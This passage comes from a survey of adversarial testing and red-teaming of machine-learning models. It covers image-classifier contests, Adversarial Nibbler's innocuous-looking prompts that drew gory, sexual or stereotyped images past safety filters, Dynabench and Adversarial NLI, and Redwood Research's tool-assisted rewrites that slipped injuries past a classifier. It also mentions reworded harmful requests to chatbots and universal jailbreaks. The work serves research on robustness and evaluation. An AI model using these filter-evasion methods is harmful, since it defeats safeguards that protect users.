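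Those percentages overstate the contestants' success because they leave out the 4,104 pairs without a clear answer. Of all 10,668 pairs, about 45% had a clear answer and fooled at least one model, and about 15% fooled four or more. The 15% is probably closer to the contest's standard, since a contestant had to beat the average of several models. The counts also don't show how many of the errors were confident, which matters because Google wanted unknown unknowns.

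### What confused the classifiers

Two researchers examined about a fifth of the pairs and listed reasons for the errors, and the second group of raters then chose from that list. Among the 710 pairs that fooled every model, 55% involved a lookalike, such as a bat under the label "bird", 33% an unusual depiction, and 30% a misleading background. Some pairs had more than one reason. Among all the pairs that fooled at least one model, unusual depictions were the most common reason at 38%, followed by backgrounds at 28% and lookalikes at 23%. Lookalikes were therefore the errors that the models most often shared. This may be due as much to the models as to the images, because all six models were variants of one design.

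Contestants also submitted different kinds of pictures for different labels. Raters agreed that 702 of the 877 "chopsticks" pictures showed no chopsticks and that 428 of the 539 "muffin" pictures showed no muffin. For "bird", the most popular label, they found 1,305 clear birds and only 43 clear non-birds.

Raters were divided or unsure about the other 1,433 bird pictures, which included a painting of a bird, a sports team's mascot and a whole roast chicken. For one drawing, 92% of the American raters accepted the label "bird", while 86% of the Indian raters were unsure. The wording of the question mattered too. The first group was asked whether the object was in the picture, and the second was asked whether a machine's answer was correct. The two groups' verdicts differed for 36% of the pairs that both saw, although a clear yes from one group was almost never a clear no from the other.

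Google Research complained that test sets leave out the natural ambiguity of the real world, but it also asked for images that people can reliably interpret. A model hasn't clearly failed if its label for a picture of a roast chicken matches only half the raters' answers. But discarding every such picture would produce another test set without that ambiguity. Parrish and colleagues recommend measuring the disagreement and recruiting raters from the communities that a model will affect.

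The photographs are real, like the web pages in Beat the Machine, but that doesn't show how often similar ones reach a working service or whether its users would mind the mistake. The ten contestants also chose which labels to work on, and more than a quarter of their pairs were for "bird".

### AdaVision: searching for patterns with a program's help

CATS4ML produced a long list of errors, and the researchers looked for patterns in it afterwards. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduced AdaVision, a tool that looks for patterns during the search. A tester types a description such as "stop sign", and AdaVision retrieves matching pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of 5 billion images with accompanying text, and runs the model under test on them. The tester then marks a few results as pass, fail or off-topic. The next search combines the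 description with up to three of the marked pictures, preferably failures, so it returns more pictures like those the model failed on. GPT-3, a language model, suggests further descriptions to try, based partly on those that have already produced many failures.

The "off-topic" mark also covers pictures that would be unrealistic for the model's intended job. A tester checking a detector for use on roads can reject a cartoon stop sign, for instance. One person decides what counts as realistic, but at least they have to decide it while searching.

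Forty people with training in machine learning tried the tool for 15 to 20 minutes each. They found nearly twice as many failures with it as with a plain search of the same collection. Twelve found two or more failure-prone groups of pictures with the tool, compared with one person using the plain search. Google's commercial object detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow, and a leading image classifier tended to label pictures of kitchen counters as microwaves.

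Gao and colleagues tested whether such groups were real failure modes by collecting new pictures that fitted each description. The classifier failed on 28% of them, compared with about 8% for groups that an automatic method had proposed and 1.3% for plain photographs of the same objects. The comparison favours AdaVision somewhat, because it used the five groups with the most failures for each kind of object. But the pictures were new, so the classifier would not have kept failing on a group where its earlier failures were only chance.

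Unlike the errors that Ipeirotis's team collected, the groups were also useful for repairing the classifier. The researchers retrained it on 600 pictures from 30 groups. Its accuracy on new pictures from those groups rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, while its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test collection, stayed at 88.4%. Accuracy on matching pictures from a Google image search also rose, from 76.7% to 90.6%, so the improvement was not specific to LAION-5B. The experiment covered only six kinds of object and one very large model, and the researchers warn that smaller models may be more likely to lose existing abilities when retrained.

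### Adversarial Nibbler: harmless words, harmful pictures

An image classifier can fail on a photograph that already exists, but a text-to-image model, which produces a picture from a written description (a prompt), fails only when somebody writes one. How realistic a failure is therefore depends on whether people would plausibly type the prompt. By 2023, developers had dealt with many of the cases in which a user openly asks for a gory picture. Google, several universities and other partners ran a public contest, Adversarial Nibbler, to find the failures that remained.

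*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest for "implicitly adversarial" prompts, which it defines as prompts that lead a model to produce unsafe images for reasons that are not obvious. The text itself seems safe. Some participants described a harmless red liquid and received images of what looked like blood. Others used a negation that the model ignored, or mentioned an ordinary place or activity and received nudity or an ethnic stereotype.

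Some people write such a prompt to get a forbidden picture past the filter, while others don't want a forbidden picture at all. A builder might respond to the two cases differently. Participants had to name the technique behind each prompt, which helps somewhat in telling the cases apart. For half of the submissions they chose "no concrete attack", meaning they could not tell why the model had failed.

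A participant typed a prompt on Dynabench, a website for testing models interactively, and saw up to 12 images from five models (DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion). The site didn't reveal which model made each image. Participants could rephrase the prompt and try again as often as they liked, and the site recorded every attempt. When they found a harmful image, they selected it and answered four questions, giving the technique the prompt used, a plain description of the picture, the kind of harm it showed, and the group of people it targeted, if any.

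Five professional safety raters then judged each submission. Participants in Dynabench tasks usually check one another's work, but the organisers thought it unethical to require volunteers to look at disturbing pictures. A submission earned 0.2 points for each rater who found the prompt safe and the image unsafe. The organisers multiplied each participant's total by a creativity score, which rewarded variety in prompts and failures. This score addressed a weakness of Beat the Machine, where workers could keep exploiting the same flaw. The rewards were a place on the leaderboard and a chance to publish at a workshop.

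In the first round, from July to October 2023, 214 people tried about 12,000 different prompts. Eighty-eight of them submitted 1,518 prompt-image pairs containing 1,240 different prompts, about a tenth of those tried. Despite the creativity score, one participant tried 7,161 prompts and supplied 37% of the submissions. Quaye and colleagues used only a random sample of that person's work so that it would not dominate their analysis.

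### How far raters, participants and filters agreed

The researchers also ran automatic safety filters on the submitted prompts and images. They counted an item as safe if at least three of the five raters called it safe, and as unsafe otherwise.

| | Raters and filters agreed | Filters passed an item that raters judged unsafe | Filters flagged an item that raters judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 58.7% | 32.8% | 8.6% |
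| Images | 86.3% | 9.9% | 3.7% |

The filters therefore passed about 69% of the prompts that the raters judged unsafe and about 14% of the images. These figures don't show how often the filters fail in ordinary use, because participants submitted only prompts that had already produced a picture they considered harmful, so the sample is full of cases that are hard for filters.

Of the prompts that both the raters and the filters considered safe, 64% had produced an image that the raters judged unsafe. A text filter could have blocked those prompts only by also blocking text that people find harmless, so developers have to check the images too, or change the model that generates them.

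The organisers had asked for safe prompts that produced unsafe images, but the raters judged nearly half of the prompts unsafe. Combining the published percentages gives about 470 pairs, or 31% of the total, with a safe prompt and an unsafe image. Quaye and colleagues think that people recognised the intention behind the wording where the filters did not. Another possibility is that the images influenced the raters, who judged each prompt and image together and may have found a mention of spilled juice more suspicious beside a picture of a massacre.

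Participants and raters agreed fairly well about sexual images. Participants reported 821, and at least three raters confirmed 769 in the collection. They agreed much less about stereotypes. Participants reported 407 cases, but at least one rater saw a stereotype in only 150 images, and at least three raters saw one in only 3. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds affect what they recognise as a stereotype, and they acknowledge that their 14 raters were probably a much less diverse group than the participants. Some participants may also have exaggerated to earn points. If differences in background explain the gap, a majority vote will discard harms that only some communities recognise, but counting every report would leave the testers' claims unchecked.

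Quaye and colleagues advise developers to test new models with both these prompts and prompts from real use, and to have people inspect at least some of the images. They decline to rank the five models, partly because the companies behind them could change the models or their filters at any time during the contest.

### Recruiting testers in sub-Saharan Africa

Visits to the site suggest that more than 70% of the participants in the first round were in North America and Europe, and almost none were in Africa. For the second round, from October 2023 to January 2024, the organisers recruited people through presentations at developer conferences in Ghana and Nigeria, online information sessions, an event in Lagos, and challenges on themes such as stereotypes and prompts in local languages (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024, *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge*). Of the 111 participants, 83 came from sub-Saharan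 Africa, representing 14 countries, and the round added about 3,000 examples.

Only 127 of 3,716 prompts, about 3%, used African languages such as Yoruba, Igbo, Swahili and Hausa. A larger number named local peoples, and some mixed English with local words or used slang that a tester in California would be unlikely to think of. Such prompts are ordinary for a service with users in Lagos, so the failures they cause are realistic even if rare worldwide.

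The new participants also disagreed with outsiders about what counts as harm. Some thought a picture of a cat's eye might be unsafe, because local beliefs associate cats with witchcraft and the image could frighten children. Aroyo and Smith-Loud present this as a cultural difference rather than a mistake. Under the first round's scoring, though, a participant who submitted that picture would have earned points only if the professional raters had shared the worry.

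## Writing questions against a live language model

Dynabench, the website that hosted Adversarial Nibbler, grew out of a method for testing language models. A person writes a question or statement, sees the model's answer at once, and rewrites the item until the model gets it wrong. Other people check that the writer's answer is right. The builders then retrain the model on the collected items, and the writers start again on the new version. Researchers call this kind of collection "model-in-the-loop".

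Unlike the workers in Beat the Machine, the writers make up their items, which researchers use both to train the next model and to test it. The items may serve one of these purposes well and the other badly.

### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to natural language inference (NLI), a standard task in which a model reads a short passage and a statement, then decides from the passage whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither.

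A worker on Mechanical Turk received a passage and one of three labels, and wrote a statement that fitted the label but might fool the model. The screen then showed the probability the model gave each label. If the model chose the wrong label, the worker explained why it might have failed and moved on. If it chose the right one, the worker wrote another statement for the same passage, with up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. Workers earned a bonus for each statement that fooled the model and passed a check by other people.

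In one passage, a goose runs onto a rugby field, the players escort it off, and the crowd chants its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. That follows from the chanting, but the model labeled it "neither". The worker guessed that the word "believe" had made the statement look ambiguous.

Two other people then judged each apparent error. If they disagreed, a third broke the tie, and the researchers threw out items on which the checkers and the writer still differed. The test set for each round contains only confirmed errors. It includes items by workers who wrote none of the training data, so that a model can't score well just by learning a writer's habits. The training set also contains the statements that the model labelled correctly, which nobody checked.

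In round 1, writers tried to fool BERT, which was trained on ordinary NLI data. In rounds 2 and 3, they tried to fool RoBERTa, a stronger model that was also trained on data from the earlier rounds. The software picked one of several versions of RoBERTa at random for each turn, so that writers would not exploit the quirks of a single version. Passages came from Wikipedia until round 3, which added news, fiction, speech transcripts and how-to guides.

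| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the data set | 18,946 | 47,460 | 102,859 |
| Apparent errors, as a share of items | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Confirmed errors, as a share of items | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Median tries per passage | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean time per confirmed error | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |

The model became harder to fool after round 1. The overall share of confirmed errors did not fall in round 3 because that round added new kinds of text, but on Wikipedia passages alone it fell again, to 6.9%. All these percentages measure how often attempts to fool the model succeeded, not how often the model fails in use.

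The share of apparent errors that the human check confirmed also fell, from 62% in round 1 to about 49% in rounds 2 and 3. A plausible reason is that writers who can no longer find clear mistakes drift towards statements whose right label is doubtful. Without the check, about half of the "failures" in the later rounds would have been mistaken or disputed labels.

Nie and colleagues had an expert classify 500 items from each round to find out what kinds of failure the workers had discovered. In round 1, 38% of the items involved numbers, mostly in dates and ages, and 53% required outside facts or further reasoning. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, later developed a more detailed scheme and used it to label the development sets of all three rounds by hand. Such labeling groups individual errors into candidate failure modes,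 though how often each type appears still depends on what the writers thought to try.

Retraining on data from all three rounds helped unevenly. RoBERTa then labelled 73.8% of the round 1 test correctly, but only 48.9% of round 2 and 44.4% of round 3, compared with 33% for random guessing. A version that saw only the statements, without the passages, did almost as well on the last two rounds, at 46.3% and 42.8%. Nie and colleagues attribute the small gap to the difficulty of the tests.

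### Dynabench

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the procedure into a permanent public website. They argued that fixed tests no longer stayed difficult for long. GLUE, a collection of language tests, was saturated within a year, though its creators had thought it was beyond the methods of the day. Yet models with superhuman scores still failed on simple examples. Dynabench would collect a new test against the best current models whenever the old one became too easy. Kiela and colleagues looked for a model's worst cases because a system in a critical setting has to cope with them.

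The site opened with four tasks: NLI, answering questions about a passage, classifying sentiment as positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. The organisers knew that text written to fool a model could be unnatural, so in the sentiment task they tested a remedy by having some workers write sentences from scratch and others edit real sentences from product or service reviews. The workers who edited usually changed a lot, and their sentences were more varied than those written from scratch. For hate speech, the organisers hired and trained analysts instead of paying a crowd, but they still made up their examples.

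Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, describe what the work was like from the writer's side. The three of them, all with postgraduate training in linguistics or language technology, wrote 100 questions for a contest on the site and spent almost 30 hours on it. Working alone, they needed about 25 minutes for each question that fooled the model. (Other researchers later made the time needed to find a failure their main measure, for a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries.)

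Part of the problem was the scoring rule, which counted the model's answer as correct if it shared enough words with the writer's. When the right answer was a sequel to the film *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*, the model answered with the film itself, and the site marked it correct. The model got ten of the 100 questions wrong but was marked correct. Because the model tended to give short answers, the writers adapted by asking for things like the "full location" of a television plot. They thought many of their successful questions were unnatural and probably of little use for real applications, and proposed that such sites add a score for naturalness.

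### Whether the questions make good training data

Nie and colleagues reported that their items were also better training data. When they replaced part of the ordinary NLI data with the same amount of adversarial data, RoBERTa did far better on the adversarial tests and about as well as before on the ordinary ones. But the ordinary data came from earlier projects that used different writers and often much shorter passages, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of writing against a model.

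Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, isolated the effect of writing against a model with a randomised study. They recruited 984 workers, 741 of whom wrote questions about the opening words of Wikipedia articles. Workers were randomly assigned to write against the models BERT or ELECTRA, or against no model. All worked from the same pool of 10,000 passages and earned 75 cents for five questions. Those writing against a model earned another 15 cents for each question it got wrong, so they could double their pay.

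The researchers then built three training sets of equal size. The first contained the questions that had fooled the model. For each passage, the second contained the same number of questions, drawn at random from all those the adversarial writers had asked, and the third contained the same number from the ordinary writers. They trained several models on each set. The table gives the share of answers that RoBERTa got exactly right after training on each set, when the model the adversarial writers had attacked was BERT.

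| Training questions | Test on older adversarial questions | Test on news questions | Test on trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written without a model | 12.8% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Written against BERT, random selection | 21.3% | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| Written against BERT, successes only | 21.9% | 33.8% | 37.0% |

Training on adversarial questions usually helped with other adversarial questions and hurt elsewhere. When the researchers trained BERT in the same way, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results on 9 of 12 outside collections, by more than 10 percentage points on 6 of them. One exception was DROP, an outside collection whose makers had also used a model in the loop, where training on adversarial questions often helped.

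Keeping only the successful questions raised scores on the adversarial test by almost nothing and lowered them by about six points on news and trivia. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model matters more than succeeding. Trying changes what people ask. In comparable samples, ordinary writers produced 148 questions beginning with "when", while the questions that fooled BERT included only 50. BERT was probably good with dates, so workers learned to avoid them. One worker, ignoring the instructions, asked for the number "one digit less than the largest number in the passage". The checkers removed most such questions, but some remain in the data.

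A model trained only on such questions is suited to users who rarely ask when something happened. Adding the original ordinary data made up for some of the loss in performance, though not on every dataset.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round against models that never changed. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when writers keep writing and builders keep updating the model. To make 20 rounds practical, they limited the task to ten paragraphs from old books and asked only whether a statement definitely followed from the paragraph.

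Three separate groups of workers wrote 550 statements a round. One group wrote without a model, another wrote against the same RoBERTa model throughout, and the third wrote against a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round, about once a day. At least three people then labelled each statement without seeing the writer's label. The researchers kept a statement if all three agreed or, after a disagreement, if four out of five did.

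For the final test, the three researchers who led the writing produced 680 statements about the same paragraphs, and five outside specialists wrote 320 more, all without using a model. Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but more of it helped little after that. By round 20, data from the group with the retrained model was clearly ahead, with 84.4% accuracy and 26% fewer errors than ordinary data. Data collected against the unchanging model fell in between. People scored 93.2% on the test.

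The advantage was smaller for ALBERT, a newer model that was not used in the collection. It reached 85.8% accuracy with data from the retrained-model group and 83.1% with ordinary data, so the adversarial data led to about 16% fewer errors. Each adversarial statement also cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, although Wallace and colleagues calculate that the adversarial statements were still better value.

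These findings are compatible with the randomised study, which covered only a single round. Wallace and colleagues also found ordinary data better at that early stage. Writers can keep exploiting the same weakness in a model until it is retrained, and then they have to look for another. In the 20-round study, statements written against the retrained model became steadily more complex, while those written against the unchanging model did not.

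The studies also differed greatly in how much data they collected per passage. Wallace and colleagues collected about 700 training items per paragraph, enough to cover each one from many angles. The BERT training sets of Kaushik and colleagues had about three questions per passage. Kaushik and colleagues tested on news, trivia and biomedical questions, while Wallace and colleagues tested mainly on new statements about the ten paragraphs their models had been trained on. When Wallace and colleagues tried two outside collections, training on adversarial data gave no advantage over training on ordinary data, or even over the starting model. So neither study gives builders reason to expect that adversarial questions about one kind of text will make a model more reliable on another.

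More rounds may not always help. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, proved that when data collection and training simply alternate, performance improves at first but can stall after only three rounds. Wrong or disputed labels make the result worse. The proof shows only that a stall is possible, and Wallace and colleagues had unusually strict label checks.

### The dispute over benchmarks

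Researchers use benchmarks, which are shared tests, to compare models and to measure how good they are. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that a test set made up of a model's errors can't measure how good the model is. A model that answers 99% of a million questions correctly still gets 10,000 wrong. On a test made up of those 10,000 questions, it will score zero, and similar models will score close to zero. The zero results from how the questions were chosen, and a much worse model tested on its own errors would also score zero.

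Bowman extends the argument to people. On many language tasks, careful readers sometimes disagree with the majority for good reasons. Such a reader would score 0% on a test made up only of the items where they disagree with the majority.

An item from Adversarial NLI shows how such disputes get in. The passage defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons, and a worker wrote that melee weapons are good for both kinds of combat. The official label is "definitely incorrect", but one of the three checkers chose "neither", and a reader who agrees with that checker gets the item wrong. The data set as a whole is far from Bowman's extreme. The expert who read 500 items per round found only 3% to 4% ambiguous or debatable, though keeping the figure that low took a costly check.

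Comparing models raises a separate problem, because the scores depend on which model the writers attacked. Nie and colleagues found that, after training on the first two rounds and ordinary data, RoBERTa scored 91% on MultiNLI, an ordinary NLI test, compared with 86% for BERT. But on the round 3 test, BERT scored 33% and RoBERTa 20%. The round 3 writers had attacked that same version of RoBERTa, so the test contains its mistakes rather than BERT's.

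Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this effect with 18 models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Most of their evidence concerns a cheaper method, in which a program deletes the items from an existing test that are easy for a chosen model. The ranking of the 18 models changed with the model that did the filtering, and nearly every model fell several places on a test it had filtered. Filtering with stronger models also left more items on which human labellers had disagreed. Phang and colleagues had only two data sets that people had written against a model. These were harder for every model, and somewhat more so for the one attacked, but stronger models still tended to do better. The researchers consider this evidence too limited for firm conclusions.

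In a talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman calls writing questions against a live model "unfixably broken" as a way to make benchmarks, but recommends it for analysing models and perhaps for training them. He points out that making a test harder doesn't make it more representative of the task. He wants researchers to decide which kinds of language matter, hire careful people to collect a representative sample, and check it thoroughly, even if the test ends up small. Writing some questions against a model first could help them decide what to include.

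Kiela and colleagues had foreseen several of these objections. One is that scores on a moving benchmark can't be compared over time. They reply that machine translation researchers already accept this, since they use a new test every year and don't compare a 2016 score with one from 2014. They advise scoring models on all rounds, perhaps with more weight on recent ones, and on good fixed tests too. They also suggest having writers attack several kinds of model at once. They admit that crowd workers' text may be unnatural and would combine it with naturally occurring data. They also concede that they have no guarantee for models that don't yet exist.

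*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a service, connected to Dynabench, where developers upload the model itself instead of reporting their own scores. The organisers can then run old models on new rounds of questions and compare results over time, but the questions still come from the mistakes of whichever models the writers attacked.

*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) addresses Bowman's point about people more directly. It proposes a score based on the answers of both people and models. A statistical procedure uses those answers to estimate how skilled each person or model is and how difficult each question is. A good adversarial question is hard for models and manageable for people. Bamboogle, one of the adversarial collections the paper examined, failed that standard because models did better on it than people did.

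These replies make moving benchmarks more useful for comparing models, especially if the question writers targeted none of the models being compared. But they don't answer Bowman's objection to absolute scores. A model that scores 44% on round 3 still fails most of the questions that another model was confirmed to have answered wrongly, and the score doesn't measure the share of language that the model understands.

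### Programs that write and check the questions

Human writers are expensive. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of an Adversarial NLI item at about $1, compared with 50 and 64 cents for items in two ordinary collections, and expected it to rise as models improved. Language models can now do much of the writing. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), evaluations that change over time increasingly rely on machine-written test cases that researchers use only once.

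*Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole cycle for NLI. A language model from the Llama 4 family takes a passage, a label and a few similar examples, and generates new statements. The program keeps the statements that the classifier under test, a small version of RoBERTa, gets wrong. Three other language models then judge each remaining item, which is kept only if all three agree with the intended label. For each method of choosing the examples, roughly 6,000 to 6,600 of about 30,000 candidates passed both filters.

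The program next groups the surviving errors by similarity into likely failure modes, such as mistakes about negation or numbers, and a small network learns which groups to use for retraining. It is a bandit method, like the one that Lakkaraju and colleagues used to decide where a person should look for errors, but here the reward depends on what happens after the repair:

$$G = \Delta_{\text{rob}} - \beta_f\,\Delta_{\text{forget}} - \beta_c\,\Delta_{\text{cost}}.$$

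$\Delta_{\text{rob}}$ is the classifier's gain on a set of hard validation items, $\Delta_{\text{forget}}$ is any loss on ordinary ones, and $\Delta_{\text{cost}}$ is the share of the data budget used. The weights $\beta_f$ and $\beta_c$ set how much the last two count. A group of errors that improves the classifier on hard items but worsens it on ordinary ones therefore scores lower, which addresses the harm that Kaushik and colleagues measured.

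The classifier gained about 6 percentage points on Adversarial NLI, 4 on the ordinary collection it was first trained on, and 17 on MultiNLI. Training on 685,000 machine-written items that did not target its errors raised its Adversarial NLI score by 2 points. Unchecked machine-written errors alone accounted for about 4 of the 6 points, so judging and selection added a smaller but useful gain of about 2 points.

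Requiring all the judges to agree removes many disputed items, but it also removes items on which the judges make the same mistake as the classifier, because they reject the intended label. The method is therefore much better suited to repairing a small model with the help of larger ones than to finding errors that the larger ones share.

Automatic judges can also report failures that aren't there. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) used software to reword harmful requests that two commercial chatbots had refused. Automatic classifiers flagged 312 cases of a chatbot complying with the new wording, but human readers confirmed only 19. In the rest, the request had lost its harmful meaning or the chatbot had not complied.

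Oj, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Adversarial Loops*, need no judge because they choose problems whose answers are known in advance. They test shortcuts that make a language or video model more efficient, for instance by compressing what it stores about a long text. One AI agent writes programs that hide facts in long documents and test whether the model can retrieve them. A task counts as a failure of the shortcut only if the full model does well on it and the model using the shortcut does worse by a set margin, which rules out impossible tasks. Another agent then redesigns the shortcut, and the search begins again.

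The redesign raised one compression method's score on the agent's own tasks from 0.35 to 0.97, but raised its score on an established benchmark by only 0.77 points. A method for handling longer texts improved from 0.20 to 0.90 on the agent's tasks and gained 6 points on an outside test. As with human writers, the improvement was largest on the kind of item the search had produced. The agent's tasks must be solvable and make the shortcut fail, but the procedure does not check whether a user would ever send one.

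## Measuring how long it takes people to break a classifier

The workers who wrote Adversarial NLI needed three to six minutes, on average, for each confirmed error. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, made this kind of figure a main result of *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). They were concerned with systems for which a single failure could be a catastrophe. Such a system has to fail so rarely that a random sample will contain hardly any failures, so the researchers measured how long people took to find one.

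The experiment used an injury in a made-up story as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. The researchers chose injuries because untrained people can recognise them and small language models handle the task fairly well.

### A filter for injuries in fan fiction

A language model that the researchers had adapted to fan fiction received three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A classifier then scored how likely the new sentence was to introduce an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the software discarded the sentence and the language model tried again, up to 100 times. A failure was a sentence that introduced an injury but that the classifier let through.

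An injury meant any harm to a living person or animal that was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. The fourth sentence had to introduce the injury, or reveal that one already mentioned was worse than a reader would have expected. Labellers went by the most natural reading of the text.

Rejecting a harmless sentence matters little here because the model can write another, so the threshold could be very strict. The researchers asked people to compare filtered continuations with unfiltered ones, and chose the lowest threshold that barely reduced quality, about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that setting the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, yet people preferred the filtered continuation slightly more than 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

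### Three rounds of attacks

The original classifier was trained on 166,210 labelled texts, about 10% of them injurious. In the first round of attacks, contractors typed their own stories into a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a text if they considered it injurious and its score was below 0.05, a much looser limit than the final threshold. This produced 1,492 training examples. GPT-3 then paraphrased the contractors' texts, adding 12,514 examples that the classifier had accepted. Labellers found an injury in only 21% of these. In the last round, contractors used an editing tool to rewrite injurious texts, producing another 4,904 examples.

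The researchers retrained the classifier after each round. They removed an ordinary text for every adversarial one they added, so that any improvement would come from the kind of data, not the amount.

The editing tool highlighted the words that most affected the score. Clicking on a word opened a list of plausible replacements from another language model, with those that lowered the score most at the top. In one documented session, an editor lowered the score of a passage about searching through dead bodies from 0.67 to 0.002 in 23 minutes. The editor's own rewording raised the score twice, and the tool's suggestions lowered it again each time.

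### What retraining changed

For the final measurement, contractors spent 14 days trying to break four versions of the classifier, now set to the strict threshold. Each day, the software gave each contractor a random version without revealing which one. Contractors clocked in and out, and the software clocked them out after five idle minutes. Two other contractors checked every submitted text, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers divided the total working time by the number of successful rewrites. They also ran a smaller experiment to time contractors who worked without the tool.

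| Average time per failure (95% interval) | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

Retraining therefore about doubled the time, with or without the tool, and the tool saved contractors more than a third of it.

Retraining made no measurable difference on ordinary text. Labellers found 2,447 injuries in 100,033 new texts, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of them. Ziegler and colleagues estimate that about 3 in 100,000 sentences would still contain an injury after filtering by the original classifier and about 2 in 100,000 after filtering by the final one, but the margins of error are far wider than the difference between the two estimates. The classifier got no worse, unlike the question-answering models that lost accuracy on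 news and trivia after adversarial training.

Most of the misses were doubtful cases. The final classifier passed a remark that a man hadn't looked good the last time someone saw him, which could mean he was ill or drunk. It also passed a line hinting that somebody had died in an earlier life. It caught the original classifier's one clear miss, a sentence implying that a character called Alex had died.

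### Why count minutes instead of hits

A larger sample could show whether retraining made the filter safer in ordinary use, but distinguishing a failure rate of 3 in 100,000 from half that rate, with the usual statistical margins, would take about 1.5 million texts for each classifier. The researchers had 100,000 texts, each labelled at least twice. Measuring how long contractors took to break each classifier showed a clear difference within two weeks.

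A hit rate could not have distinguished between versions of the classifier, because the web page accepted only texts that the classifier had already passed, so every submission counted as a failure. The score changed with every edit, and a contractor might try dozens of wordings before submitting one. A measure of time includes this searching, which the hit rates in Beat the Machine left out. It also distinguishes between unsuccessful searches of different lengths. Finding nothing in a thousand hours is much stronger evidence that failures are hard to find than finding nothing in ten, but the hit rate is zero in both cases.

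The measure's weakness is that it depends on the testers and their tools. Contractors took 26 minutes to break the final classifier with tools to help them and 44 minutes without. Pay presumably matters too, but Ziegler and colleagues could not report hourly wages because another company handled the contracts.

The test may also have overstated the retrained classifier's robustness, because the classifier had been trained on similar attacks. Its last batch of training data came from the same tool that contractors used in the final test, so it may have partly learned to recognise the tool's peculiar wording. That doesn't easily explain why the time to break the classifier also doubled for contractors who worked without the tool, although the training data included texts written without it too.

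The times also depend on what counts as a failure. Because of a misunderstanding with a supplier, the people who checked the final texts could not answer "unsure", so many borderline cases were recorded as injuries. The first two checkers disagreed on 10% of the adversarial texts, compared with 0.4% of the ordinary ones. A stricter standard would have led to fewer successes and longer times throughout.

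### What a researcher found in an hour

Contractors found milder failures against the retrained classifiers. One researcher rated the severity of ten texts that beat each version, without knowing which version each text had beaten, and the average severity fell as training went on. Among these texts, the most severe one that beat the original classifier referred to the loss of a hand, while the most severe one that beat the final classifier only hinted that a character's father was dead.

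This is less reassuring because the contractors were told to lower the score while keeping the text violent, not to look for the worst injuries they could get through. A faint hint of violence is presumably easier to get past a classifier than a plain statement. A member of the research team used the same tool and, after about an hour, found a much more blatant example. In it, a couple are enjoying a garden, and then a sentence begins "His heart exploded, and he died instantly" and goes on to say that he had first recommended camouflaged ships and occasional espionage.

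Ziegler and colleagues think the researchers did better partly because they searched using different rules of thumb. A single find by one person doesn't give an average time, and an hour isn't enormously longer than 26 minutes. But the find does show that the classifier could miss explicit deaths, even though the contractors' milder texts alone would have suggested that it reliably caught them.

### Whether the odd prose makes the failure contrived

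It is hard to imagine a fan-fiction writer producing that sentence, and the story-writing model would hardly ever produce it either. The editing tool also let the researcher write all four sentences, whereas in normal operation a user could supply only the first three and the model would write the fourth. The example shows that the filter would pass such a sentence, but not whether the filter would ever receive one in normal operation.

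For most products that would be a good reason to ignore it. The calculation changes when one failure is a disaster. If each use has a probability $p$ of failure, the probability of at least one failure in $N$ independent uses is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

At the final classifier's estimated rate of 2.2 in 100,000, a system that wrote 100,000 sentences would have an 89% chance of letting through at least one injury. To bring that chance below 1%, $p$ would have to be no more than about 1 in 10 million. The failures that remain at such rates are likely to be strange, but an attacker, if there is one, won't mind clumsy prose. A builder would also want to know that the classifier misses a man's heart exploding, however the sentence continues.

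It is still unclear how closely strange failures resemble natural ones. Training on thousands of contractors' texts did not measurably reduce failures on ordinary stories, but those failures were already so rare that a real reduction could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Hours per failure in later work

Since 2025, reports on commercial chatbots have used similar figures. Anthropic guards its chatbot Claude with classifiers meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its testers try to find a "universal jailbreak", a single approach that gets detailed answers to all or nearly all of a list of forbidden questions.

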